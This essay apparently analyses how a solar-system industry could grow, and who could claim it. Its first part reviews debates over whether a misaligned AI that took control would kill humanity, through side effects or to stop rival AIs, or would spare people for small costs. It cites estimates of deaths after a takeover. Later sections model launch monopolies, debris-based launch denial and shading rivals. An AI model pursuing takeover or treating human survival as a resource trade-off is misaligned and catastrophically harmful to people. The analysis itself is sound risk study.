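Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the same institute, returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online *Resources for Chapter 5* says the book answers the question "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) summarizes the chapter. An AI could design something that gave it more of whatever it might want from humans, such as work, trade or company. Leaving people alone would also have drawbacks for the AI, because they might build a rival AI, and keeping them alive would mean not overheating the Earth.

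In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it valued human symmetry in particular, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Egg producers treated chickens similarly, and the pressure to treat them better came from people who cared about chickens.

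*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers bees as a counterexample. Humans could exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. That reason lasts only until someone has a cheaper pollinator, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to find more efficient substitutes for nearly everything people do.

### The price of sparing the Earth for ever

The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and we receive light from its whole disc, so a collector at Mercury's distance can shade part of the Earth from anywhere inside a circle about 860,000 kilometres across. That circle covers one part in 73,000 of the sphere at that distance, rather than the one part in 2.2 billion we get by treating the Sun as a point. Leaving a permanent gap there would be awkward, because the gap has to follow the Earth, and every unpowered orbit around the Sun passes through the plane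 of the Earth's orbit.

Collectors could instead turn edge-on as they crossed the circle. If all the light that passed them were wasted, the AI would lose one part in 73,000 of its power, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. A second layer of collectors further out could catch nearly all of that light except what reached the Earth, which would bring the loss back to around one part in 2.2 billion.

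The AI would have to give up more to spare the Earth if it wanted the Sun itself, because leaving the Sun to shine would mean giving up a whole star. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) describes the Sun as raw material for computers because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. But an AI that fed the Sun to a black hole could power lamps over the Earth for five billion years with about three trillionths of the Sun's mass, though the Earth would also need something to orbit. And if the AI could reach everything within Ord's limit, even a whole star would be one part in 10²⁰ of its resources.

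### The price of not using the Earth first

The Earth is most useful to an AI at the beginning of its expansion, because it is the nearest large mass and has all the existing mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI that took care not to damage the Earth would therefore have to move its growth into space earlier than it otherwise might.

The energy stored in living things shows how much timing matters. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Applying that ratio to the whole planet, which is generous, gives 1.5 × 10²³ joules. That would supply humanity for 240 years at its present rate of energy use, but the Sun emits as much in less than half a millisecond.

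In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated the delay. The plan with the shortest delay would be to use the Earth at full speed until industry could build shelters, pause while people moved into them, and then resume. Greenblatt thinks this would probably cause a delay of less than a month. It would keep people alive but might boil the oceans. Preserving the planet by growing in space instead would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one.

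Limiting warming to one degree would cap the AI's waste heat on Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts. If the AI instead let the surface reach 100 °C, the Earth could shed at most about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts of extra heat, enough for roughly eight more doublings of the AI's power use. To protect the climate, the AI would have to do those doublings in space. That would delay it by roughly a year if each doubling took six weeks longer there than on Earth, or four years if each took six months longer.

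Greenblatt's lower figure seems optimistic, since builders in space would have to redesign most of their industries. But they would have a lot of help from the ground. If a tenth of the power at the ceiling went to launchers that were 10 per cent efficient, they could lift 8.6 billion tonnes a year. That mass would make enough collectors, of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg assume, to add about 10¹⁵ watts of power each year at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A delay of one to four years seems a fair guess.

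The table shows what different AIs would lose. The first column counts only galaxies that move out of reach during a delay. The second is based on the Sun having five billion years left. The last is based on an equal rival that doubles its industry every year and doesn't wait.

| What the AI gives up | Patient, wants everything within reach | Patient, wants only the Sun's output | Wants only the Sun's output, discounts at 3% a year | Racing a rival |
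|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, for ever | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25% | 6% |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3% | 50% |
| Three years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8% | 88% |

A patient AI that wants the whole reachable universe would lose about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as much from a one-month delay as from giving up the Earth's sunlight forever. Arguments about leaving a gap in the swarm around the Sun to light the Earth therefore address only the smaller loss from sparing the planet. Both losses are tiny unless the AI is impatient or has a competitor.

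### How expansion could kill people without using the Earth

An AI could take no material from the Earth and still make it uninhabitable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that when an uncaring AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

One such side effect is darkness. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once an AI encloses the Sun. That would happen if the swarm beamed its energy elsewhere, but a swarm that computes at Mercury's distance has to radiate all its energy as heat, so the Earth would still receive about 1,360 watts per square metre. This energy would arrive as infrared, which crops can't use, so crops would need lamps. If they turned 1 per cent of the lamplight into food, feeding eight billion people would take 8 × 10¹³ watts of light, four times humanity's present energy use.

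Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but they would add heat. Peters concludes that people inside a complete sphere would need machinery to control the planet's temperature. If the inner face of a 300 K shell radiated freely, each square metre of the Earth would receive 460 watts from it on top of the 240 watts of sunlight it absorbs on average. The planet would have to reach about 60 °C to radiate away this total, even without a greenhouse effect. Mirrors on the inner face would reduce the heating, but the shell's builders would have to choose to install them.

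The AI might also attack people to protect itself. Soares argues that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing everyone looks easier than guarding against that. In the comments on the same post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that an advanced civilisation could make the danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 48,000 watts for every person alive, enough to run a great deal of surveillance. An AI that still depended on the Earth's power stations would not have that surplus, so this motive is strongest early on.

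Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' delay hardly matters to a civilisation as a whole, but it could make one side lose the war. Levin adds in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that people would fight back if industry were destroying their surroundings, and therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

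### Would a little care be enough?

Christiano's main reply to Soares is that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, on helping strangers, and on honouring gods that many of the people paying doubt exist. Christiano thinks that if an AI's preferences are as messy as ours, some of them will probably concern the civilisation that built it. Even so, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent.

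Greenblatt reached a similar figure by adding up the possible causes. Given a takeover by misaligned AI, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. Greenblatt estimated an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be caught in a race, or never get round to such a minor task. Greenblatt later became more pessimistic, and put the chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival at only 35 per cent. A delay of about six months would take a ten-billionth of its resources, according to the first column of the table.

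Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about *something* like humans, but argues that it may not care about existing people. Humans who set out to preserve nature might also remove its parasites and its suffering, and an AI might similarly replace us with an improved copy. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's supplement, lists other ways a small preference could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring in the right way is a narrow target.

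Greenblatt answered a similar objection by asking what humans would do if they met weaker aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet. Greenblatt doubts that we would do anything as bad as killing them, and thinks respect for the wishes of existing beings is a fairly natural preference. Critics in the same discussion replied that this generalises from a single species. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no other case to support their confidence that such respect is rare.

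Another commenter questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI with a linear goal would compare humanity's survival with whatever else it could do with the same resources. Ord estimates that a one-year delay puts three galaxies out of reach, and an AI might like people and still prefer the galaxies. Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of care is a willingness to make small sacrifices in real decisions, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy.

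An AI that reasons like the fruit buyer would have a weaker case for sparing the Earth in a bigger universe. If twice as many galaxies were within reach, a year's delay would lose the AI the same fraction of them, but twice as many galaxies.

### Payment from someone else

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. It could one day meet aliens who valued human survival. Some philosophers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. For example, humans who kept control of their AI in another branch of the universe might reward AIs in their own branch on behalf of people in ours. Greenblatt gave a 75 per cent chance that some kind of trade would make saving people worthwhile, if the AI cared about such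 deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, but regards most versions of this as death. A critic of Greenblatt's essay pointed out that stored copies would attract more kinds of buyer than a living population, including the merely curious. The possibility of recording is also a problem for *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal to a future AI. *Epistle to the Successor* argues that the AI should spare the biosphere because it may later find a reason to want it, and restoring it would take a lot of resources. A good enough recording would keep that option open, and Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only in digital form might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, a thousandth of the upper limit for preserving the Earth.

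### Where the two sides part

Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt all accept that a wholly indifferent AI with complete power would let us die, and that saving us would take very little of a patient AI's resources. They disagree about how likely an AI that takes over is to want to save existing people on terms those people would accept, or to have a trading partner who wants that.

The size of the solar system still matters more than Yudkowsky allows. Suppose the largest share of its resources an AI would give up to save us could be anything from all of them down to 10⁻³⁰, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If saving us took a tenth of its resources, the chance that the AI would do it would be about 3 per cent. If it took a ten-billionth, the chance would be 33 per cent. But if there is also a 90 per cent chance that the AI wouldn't give up anything, the second figure falls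 to about 3 per cent, and the chance can't rise above 10 per cent if saving us takes any resources at all.

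## Could the first to expand take the solar system?

Premise 5 requires an agent that both wants the Sun's output and can take it. A state, a company or an AI that tried would probably have rivals with the same plan. If an early start were enough to shut them out, whoever built the first few collectors might own the solar system without fighting anyone.

### Outgrowing rivals and claiming new resources

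Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes two ways in which a country could come to dominate the others without attacking them. One is to grow faster on Earth. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can spend its output on more workers, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

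Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 per cent of world output, the rest have 40 per cent, and the two don't trade. By the time the larger economy has grown sixteenfold, the smaller has grown less than threefold, and the larger has 90 per cent of the total. It has 99 per cent once it has grown about 200-fold.

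This works only for a country or alliance that starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 per cent. Davidson estimates that its share would be about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

The other way is to claim resources that nobody owns. The largest of these is sunlight in space, at more than two billion times what reaches the Earth. Davidson tests this argument by considering a country with 60 per cent of world output. If it took 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, expansion would not change the balance of power. It would become dominant through space only if the competition were close to winner-takes-all, so that it could get more than 90 per cent.

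Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90 per cent of world output because of better technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and others would catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, the others would have equally good machines and far less energy and material. Forethought compares this with Russia, which used better weapons to enlarge its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and has remained powerful largely because of that land.

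Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though this is less likely. In one example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of equipment and doubles it every month for nine months. It then has $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion Davidson estimates for the rest of the world. But Davidson expects equipment to take about a year to double at first, and a government would have good reason to intervene.

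### How much a head start is worth

Exponential growth keeps the ratio between two competitors constant. If they start with equal amounts of machinery, double at the same rate and stop when they have used all the sunlight, the one that started earlier ends up with a share of

2^(L/T) / (1 + 2^(L/T))

where L is the head start and T is the doubling time.

| Head start, in doublings | First mover's final share | Head start if doubling takes a year | Head start if doubling takes six weeks |
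|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None | None |
| 1 | 67% | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| 3.2 | 90% | 3.2 years | 19 weeks |
| 6.6 | 99% | 6.6 years | 40 weeks |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10 years | 14 months |

A country that began with 60 per cent of the machinery would need a head start of 2.6 doublings to pass Davidson's test. That is about two years and seven months if the machinery doubles every year, but less than four months if it doubles every six weeks.

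A latecomer could also close the gap by spending more at the start. Suppose the first mover spends $500 million on a factory that doubles every year. A rival that begins four years later can match it for $8 billion, which many governments could afford. After a ten-year delay, matching it would cost $512 billion, and after twenty years $524 trillion, more than the value of all the productive equipment in the world today.

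The first mover would become extremely powerful well before it finished a swarm. Collectors catching a thousandth of the Sun's light would receive 3.8 × 10²³ watts. If they converted a third of that to usable power, their owner would have more than six billion times as much power as humanity uses now. An industry that started from the power of today's data centres would at that point have completed 43 of its 53 doublings.

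The same arithmetic gives rivals a strong reason not to fall behind. If everyone knows that a year's delay could halve their power relative to a competitor, nobody with the necessary technology will wait. A long head start is therefore most likely when only one party has the technology, or when only one can get its machines off the Earth.

### Launch capacity and orbits near the Earth

The United States already dominates space launch. According to Behind the Black, a space industry blog, SpaceX launched 168 rockets in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried over 70 per cent of all payload. In a November 2026 interview listed in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

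Raising the American share from 70 to 99 per cent would require a 42-fold increase in American capacity while everyone else's stayed the same. If a Starship carries about six times as much as SpaceX's present rocket, this would take roughly 1,200 Starship flights a year, eight times the number approved for its launch sites. That is possible for a fully reusable rocket, but other countries would probably add capacity too. In *China's Reusable Rocket Surge*, Fox (2025) describes Chinese engineers as moving rapidly to close the gap, although Semafor reported in June 2026 that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket.

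A launch monopoly could decide who gets most of the solar system. If one country lands 99 times as much machinery on the asteroids as its rivals and everyone's machinery doubles at the same rate, that country will still have 99 per cent of the machinery when all the sunlight is in use. Delian Asparouhov, who founded the space manufacturing company Varda, told Semafor that whoever masters business in low orbit "basically wins the rest of the solar system".

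But a rival with better machines could overcome even this lead. If its industry doubled every ten months and the leader's every twelve, it would close a gap of 99 to 1 in about 33 years. If the leader had started with the power that today's data centres use, it would then still be 20 doublings short of the Sun's whole output. The quality of the self-replicating machinery therefore matters at least as much as the number of rockets. An early start also helps with quality, because the first mover gets more chances to test and improve its designs.

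Good orbits near the Earth are also limited. An essay in The Space Review argues that the large communications constellations are using up orbital space, radio frequencies and launch capacity so fast that other users are losing out. This could give SpaceX a lasting advantage in orbital data centres, but there is far more room around the Sun. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has about 60 million times the area of a sphere around the Earth at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres.

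### Blocking a rival's sunlight

Around the Sun, a collector's distance matters more than the room available, because collectors closer in shade those further out. Surrounding the Sun also takes less area closer in, since the area needed grows with the square of the distance. At a tenth of Mercury's distance, a swarm on random orbits could catch 90 per cent of the light with 2.3 per cent of the area of a full sphere at Mercury's distance. Everyone further out would share the remaining tenth of the direct sunlight, however many collectors they had built.

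A latecomer could shade the first mover in turn, so shading is not a reliable way to protect an early lead. Shading could also start a race towards the Sun, with each party building closer in than the last.

Heat would end that race by limiting how close to the Sun equipment could work. At a tenth of Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers 910,000 watts per square metre. A lone dark panel there would reach about 1,700 K, which is close to the melting point of iron and far too hot for solar cells. A mirror that absorbed only a tenth of the light and had a dark back would stay near 1,100 K, so mirrors could work there if they sent the light to converters further out. The party with the most heat-resistant equipment would have the advantage.

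A swarm of collectors close to the Sun couldn't easily shade just one rival. It would circle the Sun in less than three days and dim the light for everyone farther out, including its owner's other collectors. It would also radiate the energy it used as heat, and those farther out could run engines on that heat if it was hot enough. So shading could take much of a rival's power but probably not all of it, and the rival would see it happening.

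### Closing off access from the Earth

A first mover might try to stop anyone else from leaving the Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers whether debris in orbit could do this. The expected number of fatal collisions for one rocket is

E = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per unit of volume, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is its speed relative to the debris and T is the time it spends among them. T is only about eight minutes for a rocket leaving the Earth, so at present E is about one in two million. Even if a runaway chain of collisions made orbit 500,000 times as dangerous, E would be 0.25. About 78 per cent of launches would get through, and reaching space would cost roughly 28 per cent more.

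Deliberately spreading debris would be more effective. On worst-case assumptions, each kilogram of millimetre-sized grains adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to E. About 41,000 tonnes, nearly three times the mass of everything now in orbit, would raise E to 7. The chance that a rocket survives is e^(−E), so a country would need about 760 launches for a 50% chance of getting at least one rocket through. With twice as much debris, it would need more than 800,000.

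The attacker would have to keep replacing the grains as they fell to Earth, and its own rockets would have to pass through them too. The strategy makes sense only for someone who already has a self-sufficient industry in space. Shielding could also defeat it, since the calculation assumes that a single grain destroys a rocket. In the comments on *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, its author wrote that deliberate debris had turned out to be "much less of a big deal" than it first seemed, but that there might be much better ways to block launches.

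One such way is to shoot rockets down from orbit. The United States plans to put interceptors in space as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence project, and Parrack and Davidson discussed whether the country could use them to "pull up the ladder" behind it. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, damaging them with ground-based lasers, or attacking launch sites. The same interceptors might also stop nuclear missiles, so a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to strike before they were ready. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

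### Why a lead might not last

Copying is usually easier than inventing, which Davidson considers the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. China and Japan, for example, grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI and robots abroad, and a buyer could take a robot apart to learn how it worked. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects the first generations of self-replicating robots to be spread across many countries too. The leader could ban exports, but it would lose income and need strict control over its own companies.

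The leader would also depend on other countries at first, because no country makes advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output by a factor of three. A leader that expected its economy to double every few months might accept that loss. Members of an alliance would also have to worry that their partners would exclude them. If 51 of 100 equal partners could exclude the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

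Collectors are also easy to damage. At Mercury's distance they travel at 48 kilometres a second, so a one-kilogram object on the same orbit in the opposite direction would hit with the energy of about a tonne of TNT. In a dense swarm, the fragments would hit other collectors. An owner with only the first few square kilometres would lack the enormous power for defence that a thousandth of a swarm would provide.

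It would also be hard to build in secret. A square kilometre of dark collectors gives off about as much heat as an asteroid a little over a kilometre wide, and astronomers have already found most of the near-Earth asteroids of that size. Collectors at about the Earth's distance from the Sun that received as much power as humanity uses would give off as much heat as an asteroid 137 kilometres across. A builder could scatter the collectors, present them as mining equipment, or hide them behind the Sun for a while. Telescopes elsewhere in the solar system would make concealment much harder, and the research needed to develop the industry would attract attention long before the first collector was in place.

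The matter might also be settled before anyone reached the asteroids. In the growth example, the larger economy has 90 per cent of world output when the total reaches 11 times its starting level, and 99 per cent when the total reaches 119 times. If energy use grew in proportion, waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.1 degrees at the first point and 1.4 degrees at the second. A country could therefore become dominant around the time heat began to push industry off the planet. The forum user JordanStone, who writes about space governance, replied to Davidson that space might add further advantages, such as shutting others out or starting an industrial explosion there first, but was not yet sure whether anyone could reach the resources early and then defend them.

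On this evidence, expanding into space looks more likely to lock in an existing lead than to create one. The main exception is if one country has a launch monopoly when self-replicating machinery first works. That country could then place nearly all of the first machines, even with a modest share of the world economy.

### What space law leaves open

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Article II forbids countries to appropriate outer space or anything in it by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article I gives every country the freedom to explore and use space. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do there, so a company can't avoid the treaty.

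The treaty does not mention mining. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while disclaiming sovereignty over the bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Critics reply that taking the material is itself a form of appropriation.

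The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020 and many other countries have since joined, take the American side of this dispute. They also provide for "safety zones", areas around a site where operators should avoid interfering with one another. According to another essay in The Space Review, the Accords are not binding, and China and Russia, which have declined to sign them, are planning their own lunar research station.

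Existing space law was not written with a Dyson swarm in mind. A firm that mines a thousand tonnes of water from an asteroid leaves the rest for others, but nobody has decided whether a firm that turns the whole asteroid into solar collectors has appropriated it. The law on sunlight is even less clear. Collecting light claims no territory, yet a swarm that collected all of it would end everyone else's freedom to use it.

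The precedents also involve very little material. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 130 grams of asteroid material between them, and hardly anyone objected to the agencies keeping it. A rule that works for such small amounts may work badly for whole planets. Even a clear ban would have limits, because a country can leave the treaty with a year's notice. If industry doubled every six weeks, it would double more than eight times in that year.

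### Proposals to wait or to share

Forethought suggests delaying large-scale use of space until people have agreed on how to divide it, so that whoever seizes resources first does not own them permanently. Governments could ban certain kinds or amounts of extraction, require international approval for each claim, or start with informal norms. The limits could apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the Earth's.

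That trigger would need a careful definition. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) puts the global space economy at more than $600 billion, already about half a per cent of world output, mostly because that total includes services like satellite television and navigation. A limit based on power generated or material mined beyond the Earth's orbit would match the concern better.

The agreement could also be temporary. Forethought's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. A clause requiring international consent for travel beyond the solar system might meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone expects to go that far soon.

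The obvious difficulty is cheating. If doubling took six weeks, a country that broke the agreement and stayed undetected for a year could end up with 99.8 per cent of the sunlight, against a rival that was otherwise its equal. Inspectors would therefore have to find violations within weeks. They could look for the heat that collectors give off, and rules that let them inspect every large mine in space would also help. But someone would also need the power to stop a violator, and an authority strong enough to control all access to space could become the kind of monopoly the agreement was meant to prevent.

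Some people object to waiting itself. A world government that forbade expansion might be very stable and never lift the ban, and competition between independent societies has been one source of moral and political progress. A ban would also limit humanity to about a billionth of the energy the Sun could provide. For anyone who cares about the long-term future, a few decades of delay would lose almost nothing, so the main risk is that a temporary ban becomes permanent.

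Dividing the resources would avoid the delay but raises questions that nobody has answered. Forethought asks whether an equal division, which sounds fair, should include future generations and digital people, and what owners may do with their shares. If every digital person got a share, whoever made copies fastest would collect the most, but limiting shares to people alive today would give a few billion individuals everything that later generations might need.

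The best time to agree on how to share the solar system may be before anyone knows who will win. Forethought points out that the United States and China might each accept a guaranteed share now, but that after winning, neither would have the same reason to share. American policy currently favours private extraction of space resources, and most governments don't regard rapid expansion into space as realistic.

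### Races between the stars

Leaving early for the stars would be a poor way to avoid a contest over the Sun. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would take 420 years to reach the nearest star. A second probe, launched 300 years later with the power of a swarm and travelling at 10 per cent of light speed, would arrive 78 years before the first. Whoever controlled the Sun's output would therefore have a large advantage in any race beyond the solar system.

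If several parties set out, competition could shape how they used what they found. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who settle around a star, build new ships and send them further out. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, only those who move at the highest sustainable speed stay near the frontier. Colonists who stop to conserve resources or build a pleasant society fall behind, leaving the frontier to those who spend whatever they find on going faster. Hanson added in a mailing-list exchange about the paper that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

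The outcome is not inevitable. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that it depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Selection also needs many generations. Crossing the galaxy in hops of five light-years would take 20,000 or more generations, but *Space races* notes that settlers who travel long distances directly go through only a few.

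With the direct method, a civilisation also gains little by burning resources to expand sooner. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares two imaginary neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts, who care only about expanding. If both use Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes, the Locusts finish their launches in six hours by devoting a whole swarm to them, while the Eudaimonians use 1 per cent of an identical swarm and take 25 days. If the probes fly at 80 per cent of light speed, the delay moves the border between the two civilisations by about ten light-days, a trivial distance when galaxies are millions of light-years apart. The Locusts would gain much more from a faster kind of probe, but developing one depends mainly on better engineering.

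Whether the first settlers could keep their territory depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) presents the argument that invasion fleets are far less efficient than projectiles that crash into their targets, because a fleet needs fuel to slow down on arrival. However, light from a projectile's launch would arrive before the projectile and warn the defender. At 90 per cent of light speed, the warning would be more than five months for a projectile from the nearest star and about 280,000 years for one from the Andromeda galaxy. A defender with a local industry could use that time to push the projectile off course or move the target.

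Lasers give no warning, because the beam arrives with the first light that could reveal it. They can miss anything that moves unpredictably, since an attacker at the nearest star sees its target as it was more than four years ago, and the beam takes just as long to arrive. But a swarm as a whole can't leave its star without giving up its power supply. If an attacker turned a third of a Sun-like star's output into a beam and spread it over a swarm at Mercury's distance from a neighbouring star, the beam would add as much as 12,000 watts per square metre to the 9,100 that the collectors already received. That might ruin solar cells, though probably not iron mirrors, and the attacker would have no power for anything else during the attack.

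Defence therefore seems to have the advantage between galaxies, but the case is weaker between neighbouring stars, and weaker still for settlers who have just arrived. A party that reached a star a few years before its rival would have only a small industry and no time to build defences, so it might still have to share the system or fight for it.
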